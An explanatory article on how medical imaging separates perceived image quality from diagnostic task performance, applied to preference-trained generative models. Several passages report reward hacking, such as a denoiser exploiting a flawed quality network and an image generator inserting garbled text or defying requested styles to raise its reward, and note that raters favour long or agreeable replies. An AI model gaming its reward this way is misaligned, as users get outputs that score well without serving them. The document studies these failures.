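# Perceived quality versus task performance: what medical imaging teaches about assessing preference-optimised generative models

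## What is the difference between an image that looks good and one that does its job?

Perceived quality is how good people judge an image to be. Task performance is how well somebody does a job with it, such as finding a tumour. The two often go together, but radiologists have long known that an image can look better and be less useful. Suppose a hospital scans a patient's liver twice by computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-ray measurements. One scan uses the standard X-ray dose. The other uses about a third of it, and a neural network then cleans up the picture. Radiologists rate the cleaned scan, which is smoother, as the better image. But only the standard scan shows a faint dark spot four millimetres wide, which is a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere). *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT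 of Liver Metastases* (Jensen, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in 51 real patients. Readers missed the smallest lesions more often on the cleaned scans, which had the better scores.

Developers of image generators and text assistants now face a version of this problem. They train their models partly on human preference. People say which of two outputs they like better, and training makes outputs of that kind more likely. Preference data alone cannot show whether the outputs people rate higher also serve their purpose better, because nobody has scored them against a known truth. Radiologists, by contrast, can often use a biopsy or a later scan to check whether the lesion was there.

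### Three ways to judge an image

In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) sort existing methods of assessing image quality into task-based assessments, subjective assessments and quantitative metrics. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears scanners and their software for sale, but the paper gives their own views, not FDA policy.

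In a task-based assessment, a reader uses an image to perform a stated task, and investigators compare the reader's answers with a reference standard, the best available record of the truth. For a phantom, a manufactured test object, the standard is its known design, such as the number of artificial lesions inside. For patients, investigators may rely on biopsy, another kind of scan or a panel of experts. They can then report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers caught, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared. Of the three methods, only this one directly measures whether the image is fit for the task.

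It is also the most laborious, because somebody has to establish the truth for every case and organise several readers to go through the images. The result may hold only for the scanner settings, software version and patient information in that test. A reconstruction method that keeps kidney stones visible may not do the same for small liver tumours. Doctors use the same scanner for so many purposes that Delfino and colleagues think testing every one is infeasible.

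In a subjective assessment, readers do not perform the diagnostic task. They give each image an overall score, often from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and the investigators pool the scores. Such a score is one form of preference rating, a term that also covers rankings and choices between two images. Ratings are cheaper to collect and easy to understand, and they come from the people who will use the images. However, readers interpret the scale differently, so one radiologist's 3 may be another's 4. The bigger limitation is that an overall score gives no information about any specific diagnostic question. A radiologist who gives the cleaned liver scan a 4 is honestly rating what is on the screen, and cannot mark it down for a metastasis that is no longer visible.

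Computed metrics need no readers at all. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), which compares an image x with a reference image y over all n pixels:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB), inverted so that higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) instead compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 when the two images are identical.

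An algorithm could erase a tumour from a CT image and still achieve a much lower MSE by reducing noise. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels has about 262,000 pixels, and at 0.7 mm per pixel a lesion 4 mm wide covers about 26 of them. If the lesion is 20 Hounsfield units (HU) darker than the liver around it, on the CT brightness scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000, erasing it completely adds about 0.04 to the MSE. Reducing the random noise across the slice from 10 HU to 9 HU lowers the MSE by 19, nearly 500 times the increase from erasing the lesion.

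SSIM agrees better with human vision than MSE does, but it has a similar weakness. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of photographs of the retina, warns that SSIM may respond too little to local changes that could be crucial medical details. Some other metrics correlate better with radiologists' ratings, according to *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024), but this doesn't show whether they predict accuracy. Researchers still use PSNR and SSIM because studies with many readers take a lot of time and money, according to the same benchmark.

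A higher score on an image metric does not guarantee better detection. In *Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer*, Kc and Zeng (2024) tested eight denoising algorithms, five of them neural networks, on scans at a quarter of the normal dose. On a patient's scans, six of the eight raised PSNR by 2.4 to 3.8 dB and also raised SSIM. Kc and Zeng measured task performance with a model observer, a mathematical stand-in for a human reader, which had to detect faint discs in simulated scans of a phantom. Denoising did not substantially improve detection, which stayed worse than at normal dose. The size of this gap may not carry over to patients, because discs on a plain background are much simpler than tumours in a liver, and the metrics and the detection task were applied to different images.

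### How CT turns measurements into an image

Cleaning up a CT scan can remove a lesion, and the way the image is made helps explain why. An X-ray source circles the patient while detectors on the far side count the photons that get through. Taking the logarithm of each count gives the total absorption along one line through the body. The scanner collects these totals from many angles, and a computer uses them to calculate the absorption at each point, which is called reconstruction.

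The counts are uncertain because photons arrive at random. If the average count is N, the actual count typically varies by about √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. This error is 1% with 10,000 photons and 2% with 2,500, so a quarter of the dose gives twice the noise. Half the dose gives about 1.4 times the noise. Real scanners come close to this. In *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of radiation dose and image quality*, halving the dose to a water phantom raised the noise from 4.62 to 6.37 HU, a factor of 1.38. The rule can fail at very low doses, where *New adaptive statistical iterative reconstruction ASiR‐V* reports a scanner that departed from it, possibly because the machine was already smoothing its images. Hospitals accept some extra noise to lower the dose because X-rays carry a small cancer risk, which matters most for children and for patients who need many scans.

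Filtered back projection (FBP) is the classical way to reconstruct a CT image. The computer spreads each measurement back along the line it came from and adds up the results. This alone would produce a blurred image, so a filter first sharpens the measurements, but it also amplifies noise. FBP is fast and was the standard method for decades, until the first commercial iterative product arrived in 2009 (Willemink and Noël, 2018, *The evolution of image reconstruction for CT*).

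Iterative reconstruction (IR) refines the image in repeated steps. In its fullest form the computer starts from a rough image, calculates what the detectors would have recorded if that image were correct, compares this with the real measurements and adjusts the image to reduce the difference. (Simpler hybrid versions mostly filter out noise before and after a single back projection.) Full IR looks for the image that minimises

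mismatch with the measurements + λ × penalty for implausible images

where the penalty typically favours smooth tissue with sharp boundaries and λ sets its weight. With λ too small the noise stays. With λ too large, small structures and faint lesions can go along with it, as Qurashi (2026), in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out. On the water phantom, a 50% setting of one hybrid method brought the half-dose noise down to 4.65 HU, almost exactly the full-dose FBP figure. Water contains no lesions, so this comparison cannot tell anyone whether a lesion would have survived.

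Deep-learning reconstruction (DLR) replaces most of the hand-written assumptions with learned ones. Developers collect pairs of scans, one noisy and one of high quality. The network turns the noisy scan into an output, a loss function measures how far that output is from the good scan, and training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference. The network gradually learns to remove noise while keeping anatomy. Arndt, Güttler and Heinrich (2021), in *Deep Learning CT Image Reconstruction in Clinical Practice*, caution that important detail is not guaranteed to survive, and that a network can create structures that mimic disease.

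Loss functions that compare images pixel by pixel tend to produce over-smooth, plastic-looking results. Qurashi notes that many researchers therefore add SSIM or other perceptual terms to better match human perception and radiologists' preferences. These terms already train DLR slightly for appearance, although no radiologist has to compare outputs.

Learned assumptions can also do better at the task than the usual metrics suggest. In *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, Abo Oraig (2026) put a small denoising network inside an iterative method and compared it with a hand-written penalty on real CT slices, at nine combinations of dose and number of angles. The network's PSNR ranged from 0.93 dB worse to 0.33 dB better, and its SSIM was lower in eight of the nine. But artificial lesions were easier to detect in its images in all nine, significantly so in six. Plain FBP with a smoothing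 filter also beat the hand-written penalty at detection in all nine. The study covers one small network, and Abo Oraig developed the CT analysis after seeing results, so it is weak evidence about which method to choose. It does suggest that computed metrics can underrate a method as well as overrate it.

One more metric turns up in nearly every CT study. The contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) is the difference in average brightness between two tissues, say a lesion and the liver around it, divided by the noise:

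CNR = |mean(lesion) − mean(liver)| / noise

A higher dose raises CNR by reducing noise, which makes faint lesions easier to see. Smoothing also raises CNR. The journal version of *Benchmarking deep learning‐based low‐dose CT image denoising algorithms* reports that the CNR of one liver metastasis was 2.17 at high dose, 0.85 at low dose, and 2.47 after a simple network denoised the low-dose scan. The denoised image scored higher than the high-dose scan, which had recorded more photons, probably because the pixel-by-pixel loss smooths the image. *AAPM tutorial. CT image detail and noise* (1992) explains that noise makes low-contrast objects harder to see and that blur has the same effect on small objects. A four-millimetre metastasis is both faint and small, so either can hide it, but CNR has no term for blur.

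More elaborate metrics are designed to predict how well observers detect lesions. The detectability index, d′, is the distance between an observer's average response with and without a lesion, in units of the response's standard deviation. Zarei, Ria and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation of Automated in Vivo Image Quality With Radiologist's Performance*, computed it from patients' scans, apparently the same ones that Jensen and colleagues used. For lesions up to 6 mm, the conventional index was 34% higher with DLR than with FBP, but the radiologists' accuracy was 26% lower. A revised formula that accounts for how DLR processes images put the index 9% lower with DLR, which is the right direction but understates the loss.

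### Training on preference

A DLR network learns from good scans, whereas preference optimisation trains a model on people's choices. Developers usually start with a generative model that can already produce pictures or text. The model produces two outputs for the same request, and a person picks the one they prefer. The developers repeat this many thousands of times, with many people.

They then train a second network, the reward model, on the choices. It takes a request and an output and returns a single score. Training adjusts it until the outputs people chose tend to score higher than the ones they turned down. It can then score new outputs without human raters, who are slow and expensive. Next, they train the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model's scores become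 less reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from.

Other methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the pairs. They make the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the original model. The best known is direct preference optimisation.

In both versions, information about correctness reaches the model only through people's choices. If people check the sums before picking an answer, a model trained on their choices may well become more accurate as well as better liked. Picking the more fluent answer instead trains the model to be fluent. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. This rewards task performance and is different from preference optimisation, though the same model may go through both.

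The terms of the two fields match up roughly like this, with a nurse's question about a drug dose as the example:

| Medical imaging | Generative models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Output | The assistant's reply |
| Reader | User | The nurse |
| Lesion | Correct answer | The right dose |
| Reference standard | Ground truth | The official prescribing information |

A missed lesion then corresponds to a reply that omits or misstates the dose, however clear and well organised the reply is. An artificial structure that looks like disease corresponds to an invented fact. The analogy fits best when the user needs something specific from the output and somebody else could check it. If a person asks for a picture to hang on the wall, there may be no equivalent of a missed lesion, and how much they like the picture is a fair measure of whether it did its job.

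## How is preference measured, and what happens when a model is trained on it?

To train a model on preference, developers first have to turn people's opinions into numbers. Radiologists and medical physicists do the same when they choose scanner settings, using methods similar to those of AI companies.

### Scores and visual grading

In visual grading, readers judge how clearly named anatomical features show up, as well as giving an overall score. *Evaluation of image quality in pediatric portable chest radiographs* (2025) used five criteria for children's chest X-rays: the main airways, the small outer airways, the vertebrae, whether the noise was acceptable, and overall quality. Readers scored each one from 1 (not fulfilled) to 5 (fulfilled), with 3 for undecided. Most of the criteria concern healthy anatomy, so the method relies on the assumption that settings which show small airways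 clearly will also show small lesions clearly.

Averaging the scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and there is no good reason to think it is. *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* describes visual grading characteristics (VGC) analysis, which uses only the order of the scores. For each possible threshold, investigators plot the share of new images that scored above it against the share of old images that did. An area of 0.5 under the curve means that readers rate the two kinds of image alike on average, and a larger area means they rate the new ones higher. Analysts calculate this area separately for each reader, as *Can the current radiation dose, in chest tomosynthesis, be reduced* explains, so harsh and lenient readers don't have to use the scale in the same way.

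The VGC curve looks like the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve that radiologists use to measure accuracy. An ROC curve shows how well readers separate diseased patients from healthy ones, whereas a VGC curve compares readers' ratings of images made in two ways. A VGC area of 0.9 means that readers clearly rate the new images higher, but they might still find fewer tumours in them.

### Paired choices

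Paired choices avoid the scale altogether. People say which of two outputs is better, and the Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into scores. It assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where a and b are the scores of A and B. Suppose people choose image A over image B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B over C in 60 of 100. The odds for A over B are 3 to 1, so a − b = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The odds for B over C are 1.5 to 1, so b − c = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Setting c to 0 gives b ≈ 0.41 and a ≈ 1.50. The model can then predict a comparison that nobody has made: A should beat C with probability exp(1.50) / (exp(1.50) + 1), or about 82%.

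Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A difference reflects how consistently people choose one output over another, not how much better it is. If 99 people in 100 choose image A over image B because they notice it is slightly less noisy, A's score is 4.6 higher, even if the noise doesn't affect anything they would do with the image.

Most reward models use the same formula. The network calculates a and b from the outputs and is trained to maximise the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made.

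### Training on radiologists' rankings

Tang, Eisenmenger and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Radiologist Knowledge Into MRI Quality Metrics for Machine Learning*, built something very like a reward model for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They took 2,916 brain slices with complete raw data, which gave them a clean reference image for each. From each slice they made two damaged versions with random amounts of blur, noise, patient motion or missing data, keeping the two fairly similar in SSIM. Seven radiologists then chose the version with the higher diagnostic quality or rated the two as similar, giving 19,344 rankings in all. The instructions named no disease or feature to look for and there was no right answer, so these were preference ratings even though the question mentioned diagnosis.

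A radiologist who saw the same pair again made the same choice about 95% of the time. Two radiologists agreed on between 54% and 78% of pairs, depending on which two were compared, so their preferences were partly personal.

Two of the radiologists also scored the images from 52 of the pairs one at a time, on a five-point scale. They gave an image the same score only 25% of the time, but their direct rankings of the same pairs agreed 70.4% of the time. Most of this gap arose because the readers used the scale differently. One reader's scores averaged about 3.1 and the other's about 4.1, so they could agree on which image was better and still give different scores. When Tang and colleagues converted each reader's scores into rankings, agreement rose to 65%. Direct ranking was also faster, taking about 4 seconds per pair instead of 8.6, and it picked up smaller differences. The readers gave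 both images the same score in 21 and 24 of the 52 pairs, but called only 7 and 4 pairs similar when they saw the images side by side.

Tang and colleagues then trained two networks to predict the majority choice. EfficientNet, a design that classifies ordinary photographs well, had 43,306 trainable weights, and IQ-Net, a simple network of their own, had 5,562. Each network took the difference between a damaged image and its clean reference and returned a score. On pairs held back from training, EfficientNet predicted 79.2% of the choices, IQ-Net 75.2%, MSE 70.3% and SSIM 66.7%.

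EfficientNet predicted preferences better than IQ-Net but was a much worse training target. Tang and colleagues trained a denoiser to produce images with the same score as the clean reference. When EfficientNet supplied the score, the images were blocky and blurred, with a high MSE. A version of EfficientNet that did not use the reference predicted preferences just as well, but the denoiser trained with it left a lot of noise in place. The denoiser trained with IQ-Net visibly reduced the noise, and its images were much closer to the clean ones.

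EfficientNet's failure looks like what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which training raises a score by exploiting its weaknesses. A network can predict which image people will choose from any cue that usually accompanies the better one, even if that cue isn't what makes it better. When Tang and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the score of a blurred image, EfficientNet's map highlighted flat central regions instead of the edges, where blur does its damage. A denoiser can therefore improve the score by changing pixels in a flat region, without restoring any edges. Testing on the held-back pairs didn't reveal the problem because they contained the same kinds of damage as the training pairs, while the denoiser could produce images unlike any of them. Tang and colleagues themselves attributed the failure to overfitting.

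IQ-Net had about an eighth as many weights as EfficientNet, so it had less capacity to learn accidental cues. It also combined information from all its layers, including the detailed ones near the input, and its maps highlighted blurred edges and added noise. Subtracting the reference was essential, because IQ-Net predicted only 49.8% of choices without it. After subtraction, the network's input contains only the error, so the surest way to match the clean image's score is to remove the error. But EfficientNet failed even with the same subtraction, so the network's size or design must also have mattered, though the study did not test the two separately.

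IQ-Net also worked as a training target for reconstructing MRI images from an eighth or a sixteenth of the usual raw data. On 500 test images, a reconstruction network trained on IQ-Net's score had a lower MSE than one trained on MSE itself, so training on preference brought the images closer to the reference images. It is less clear that this would work for an image generator, because a prompt such as "a fox reading a newspaper" has no clean reference image. The effect on diagnosis is also unknown, because no radiologist rated the final MRI images or looked for lesions in them.

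### When the score rises and quality falls

Developers fit a reward model to a limited number of choices, so its scores are only approximately right. Over-optimisation begins when raising the learned score further lowers people's actual preference for the outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this for text models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. As training moved the text model away from its starting point, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the distance, then fell. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities have changed. The usual penalty on distance did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

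Collecting more choices makes the reward model more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the average gain over the starting point is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the distance that training may move the model, σ is the spread in true quality among possible outputs, and p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given request. The formula has this shape because optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) by just 22%. If K is larger than the logarithm, the model can move further than the data can usefully guide it. The predicted shape fitted experiments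 on text models closely, although these again used a gold reward model in place of people.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with real votes. The team trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about five million votes from Arena, a site where users compare images from two unnamed models. When they optimised the image generator FLUX.2-dev against this reward model, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then got worse. Even the best version from this run beat the original generator in only 51% of comparisons according to one AI judge, and 42% according to another.

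Ban and colleagues did better by adding checklists of yes/no questions, such as whether the picture contains each requested object and, for strict requests, whether it leaves out things nobody asked for. This raised the win rate with the first judge to 64%. The generator still exploited the reward by putting garbled text into pictures that needed none and by making photorealistic images when the user had asked for a storybook illustration. They trained another version with detectors that cancelled any preference reward for such images, then averaged the weights of the two versions. In blind votes by real users, the averaged model scored 69 Elo points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

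The checklist for requested content is close to a task-based assessment, and it helped produce images that people liked more. When the checklist was used alone, however, the images won only 37% of comparisons. More votes also helped, but slowly, much as Aouad and colleagues would predict. When preference and checklists were combined, the win rate was 54% with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 and 64% with more than five million.

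Learned scores can miss defects that people would see at once. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) used 202 pairs of images in which one had visible artefacts and the other had none. HPS, a widely used preference model, gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, barely better than chance. A generator trained on HPS produced garish colours and distorted objects, including people with duplicated limbs. More votes and a better reward model could fix the extra limbs, because voters can see them, but could not restore a metastasis that had been lost from a cleaned liver scan.

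### What ratings of AI replies respond to

A reward model that copied human preference perfectly would also copy people's responses to things like length and layout. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 replies from 21 language models. Each person saw up to four replies to the same message and rated each from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared replies to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote them. For an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, the rating changed as follows:

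| Feature of the reply | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Beforehand, the participants had rated how much different qualities mattered to them. Helpfulness and factuality came top, at about 89 out of 100, and the survey did not ask about length. People who cared more about a quality did not reliably give higher ratings to replies that scored higher on a text measure of it, but those measures were crude. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of how strong each model was on each quality, people's priorities did match their ratings. People seem to reward what they say they value, as far as they can perceive it, and they perceived longer replies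 as more factual and informative.

The longer replies may have been more informative. The median reply was only 57 words long and came from a late-2023 model, so another sentence could easily have added something useful. Nobody checked the facts, and the study is observational. If people favour length because longer replies usually contain more information, a model trained on their preferences can learn to write longer replies without adding information. People also tend to reward replies that agree with the user. Preferences vary with the setting too. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Good to Be Real?* that votes on question-and-answer sites were more closely associated with emotional appeal and striking expression than with explicit reasoning.

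Asking people why they prefer something is an unreliable way to find out. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email-writing situations and asked in which one they would rather have an AI draft the email. Bradley–Terry scores from the 750 choices correlated with the effort the email would take (0.60) but not with its urgency. Yet the participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, narrowly ahead of effort. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on the choices themselves. The difference is small, and the study was about when people want help, not how good the help is. Still, it's a reason for developers to analyse what people choose as well as what they say.

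### What preference measures well

For some qualities, a person's opinion is the best measurement available. Only the radiologist can say whether an image is comfortable to read for a whole shift or whether they would accept it for diagnosis, and only the user can say whether a reply was longer than they wanted. Ratings do reflect such wishes. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. People are also good at noticing visible defects such as motion blur, garbled text or an extra arm, which need no separate test to confirm.

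Preference can also agree with task performance, especially when the readers grade features that matter for the task. In *Validation of a candidate instrument to assess image quality in digital mammography* (Boita, van Engen and colleagues, 2021), 14 radiologists looked for lesions in mammograms at four levels of image quality. Eight of them and seven physicists also graded a subset of the images on named criteria. From the best level to the worst, the average grades were 6.77, 6.15, 5.82 and 5.37, and the detection scores (partial area under the ROC curve) were 0.070, 0.066, 0.061 and 0.062. The two orders are nearly the same, though the differences in detection were small. *Comparing synthetic mammograms based on wide-angle digital breast tomosynthesis with digital mammograms* later used ten of these criteria to avoid a "beauty contest".

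## How does an observer study measure task performance?

An observer study is a task-based assessment in which readers typically decide for each patient whether a disease is present. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, explains why the percentage of patients a reader gets right is a misleading score. If 5% of patients have the disease, a physician who calls everyone healthy without looking at the images is right 95% of the time.

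Percent correct can also hide a difference between two tests on the same patients. Metz imagined 1,200 patients, 200 of them diseased. Test A finds 140 of the 200 and raises 100 false alarms. Test B finds 80 and raises 40 false alarms. Both tests give the right answer for 1,040 patients, or 87%, but Test B misses twice as many diseased patients.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. They are 70% and 90% for Test A, and 40% and 96% for Test B. But these figures don't show which test is better, because the physician reading Test B may be more reluctant to call a case positive. If that physician called more borderline cases positive, Test B would find more disease and raise more false alarms, and it might match Test A exactly. A reader's decision threshold is the level of suspicion at which they call a case positive. It varies with their temperament, how common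 they expect the disease to be, and the consequences they expect from a mistake.

### Building an ROC curve from confidence ratings

Investigators could ask a reader to go through all the images several times, being stricter on each pass. It is much quicker to ask once for a confidence rating. Suppose a reader examines 100 liver scans, half of which contain a lesion, and rates each from 1 (almost certainly normal) to 5 (almost certainly a lesion):

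| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a lesion | 3 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Normal scans | 20 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The investigators can now apply any threshold they like. If they count only the 5s as positive, the reader has found 20 of the 50 lesions and raised 3 false alarms. If they count the 4s as well, the reader has found 34 lesions and raised 8 false alarms. Each threshold gives an operating point, which is a pair of true-positive and false-positive rates:

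| Ratings counted as positive | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Percent correct if half have lesions | Percent correct if 5% have lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 67 | 91 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76 | 83 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 76 | 69 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 67 | 43 |

A reader whose ability stays the same can be right anywhere from 43% to 91% of the time. When only 5% of patients have lesions, the strictest threshold looks best by this measure, but calling every patient normal looks even better because it is right 95% of the time.

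The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It runs through the four points above and always includes the corners (0, 0), where the reader calls nothing positive, and (1, 1), where the reader calls everything positive. A reader who guesses gets a diagonal line between the corners. Better readers or better images move the curve up and to the left.

Prevalence has no direct effect on the curve, because each axis uses only one group of patients. But the mix of patients within each group does affect it, as Metz points out. Early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease, so a study of mostly large tumours would give a high curve for almost any scanner. This makes it risky to compare curves from studies of different patients.

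The curve also depends on both the reader and the images, so a low curve could be due to either, and investigators need several readers to find out which. Metz describes an early experiment in which a senior radiologist and two physicists looked for the shadow of a 2 mm plastic bead, using four combinations of X-ray film and screen. Two combinations needed essentially the same X-ray exposure, but one made the bead clearly easier to detect. The three observers' curves were very similar, which is good evidence that the difference came from the images.

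### What the area under the curve means

To compare two curves, investigators usually reduce each to the area under it, the AUC. In the liver example, straight lines between the points divide the area into five strips. Multiplying the width of each strip by its average height gives

0.06 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.54 + 0.16 × 0.76 + 0.28 × 0.89 + 0.40 × 0.97 ≈ 0.825

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

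The AUC is also the chance that the reader rates a random lesion scan above a random normal scan, with ties counted as half. The example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one lesion scan and one normal scan. The lesion scan has the higher rating in 1,900 pairs, the ratings tie in 324, and the normal scan has the higher rating in 276. Counting each tie as half gives 2,062 out of 2,500, which is 0.825 again. The two figures match because each normal scan takes up one fiftieth of the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve there is the share of lesion scans with a higher rating. The area is therefore the average of that share over all the normal scans.

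Hanley and McNeil (1982) use this fact in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* to connect ratings with another experiment, the two-alternative forced choice. The observer sees two images side by side, knows that exactly one contains a lesion, and has to say which one. If the observer always picks the more suspicious image, the proportion of correct choices will equal the AUC. The reader in the example should pick the correct scan about 33 times in 40.

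In a forced-choice test, the observer sees two images from the same imaging method, one of a diseased patient and one of a healthy patient, and must say which shows disease. The investigators can therefore mark the answer right or wrong. Preference comparisons, such as those developers collect to train reward models, also pair images, but both images usually show the same patient or were generated from the same prompt, and neither choice is wrong. To compare two imaging methods, investigators run the forced-choice test separately with each and see which gives more correct answers.

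Ratings need fewer images than forced choices to estimate the AUC with the same precision. Hanley and McNeil estimated the AUC from one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans from patients with neurological problems, with a standard error of about 0.03. They calculated that a forced-choice experiment would need about 100 pairs, or 200 images, to match that precision.

The detectability index, d′, expresses the same ability on another scale. Suppose the reader's suspicion follows a bell curve for normal scans and another of equal width for lesion scans, with centres d′ standard deviations apart. In a forced choice, the reader in effect subtracts one response from the other. The difference has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the two random errors add. The reader is right whenever the difference is above zero, so

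AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Since Φ(0.934) ≈ 0.825, d′ is 0.934 × √2 ≈ 1.32. Unlike AUC, d′ has no upper limit, so it can still separate two methods when both have an AUC close to 1. Researchers also use it for model observers, which lets them compare people and algorithms on one scale.

The bell-curve assumption allows a check, because each operating point gives its own estimate of d′, equal to Φ⁻¹(true-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate). The four estimates are 1.30, 1.46, 1.46 and 1.30, which average 1.38. The figure of 1.32 is lower because straight lines between a few points cut off some of the area under a smooth curve. In Hanley and McNeil's CT data, straight lines gave an AUC of 0.893 and a fitted curve gave 0.911. A finer rating scale reduces this loss. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance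 for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on images, mentions 7-point and 100-point scales.

### Did the reader find the right spot?

An ordinary ROC study takes one rating per patient and ignores location. A reader can miss a metastasis, mistake a blood vessel on the other side of the liver for one, and still get full credit for calling the patient positive. Scores could therefore be too high for an image-processing method that erases small lesions and leaves suspicious-looking texture elsewhere.

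The simplest remedy is the localisation ROC (LROC) curve, for which the reader rates each image and marks the most suspicious spot. A positive rating on a diseased patient counts as a true positive only if the mark is close enough to the lesion. The false-positive rate still comes from the normal patients. Because some marks miss the lesion, the true-positive rate usually stays below 1 even when every image is rated positive.

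Asking observers to locate a signal does not always add much to an ordinary ROC curve. Metz describes an experiment in which observers had to say which quarter of an image contained a faint signal, and the ordinary ROC curve was enough to predict how well they did. This makes sense when the background is the same everywhere and there is only one kind of signal to find. It may not hold for a liver, where vessels, cysts and edges can each mislead a reader in a different way.

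LROC also allows only one mark per image, which works poorly for patients with several lesions. In free-response ROC (FROC) studies, readers mark as many places as they like and rate each one. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of low-dose CT, describes the usual plot, which shows the share of lesions marked correctly against the average number of false marks per patient. Readers can make any number of false marks, so the horizontal axis has no upper limit and there is no natural area under the curve to calculate. Analysts can fix this by counting only the highest-rated false mark on each patient, which makes the horizontal axis a rate between 0 and 1.

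The area under this alternative curve is the figure of merit in JAFROC (jackknife alternative free-response ROC), which Chakraborty and Berbaum introduced in 2004. It measures how often a lesion gets a higher rating than the worst false alarm on a normal patient. Suppose a reader examines four patients:

| Patient | Truth | Reader's marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two lesions | One lesion rated 4, the other missed |
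| 2 | One lesion | Lesion rated 3 |
| 3 | Normal | False marks rated 2 and 3 |
| 4 | Normal | None |

With three lesions and two normal patients, there are six comparisons. The lesion rated 4 ranks above both normal patients, which gives 2 points. The lesion rated 3 ties with patient 3 and ranks above patient 4, which gives 1.5. The missed lesion ranks below patient 3 and ties with patient 4, where the reader also marked nothing, which gives 0.5. The total is 4 out of 6, or 0.67. An ordinary ROC analysis that took the highest rating for each patient would give 3.5 out of 4, or 0.88, because the missed lesion would no longer count. The two scales are not interchangeable. A reader who marked nothing would score 0.5 on JAFROC, and random marks in the wrong places would bring the score below that.

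Investigators have to decide in advance how close a reader's mark must be to the lesion to count as correct. *One-view digital breast tomosynthesis as a stand-alone modality for breast cancer detection* accepted marks within 2 cm of the lesion's true position. *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography* accepted a mark in the correct quarter of the breast if the reader also described the correct type of finding. A looser rule counts more lucky guesses as correct, and choosing the rule after seeing the results would let investigators favour one method.

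Researchers also have to decide whether to count patients or lesions. The dual-energy study scored each patient by their highest-rated finding, which suits a question such as "does this woman need a biopsy?" Counting lesions makes more sense for a surgeon who plans to remove every metastasis from a liver and needs to know about each one. But ten metastases in one patient share the same scan, noise and reading session, so they are not ten independent tests. JAFROC therefore estimates uncertainty by leaving out one whole patient at a time and recalculating the figure of merit, which is the "jackknife" in its name.

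### Why two readers are not enough

The examples so far have had one reader, but estimating how radiologists in general will perform on future patients requires a sample of readers as well as a sample of cases. In the standard multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) design, every reader reads every case under every condition, for example with both FBP and DLR. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the usual size as 4 to 10 readers, with 25 to 100 diseased and 25 to 100 healthy patients.

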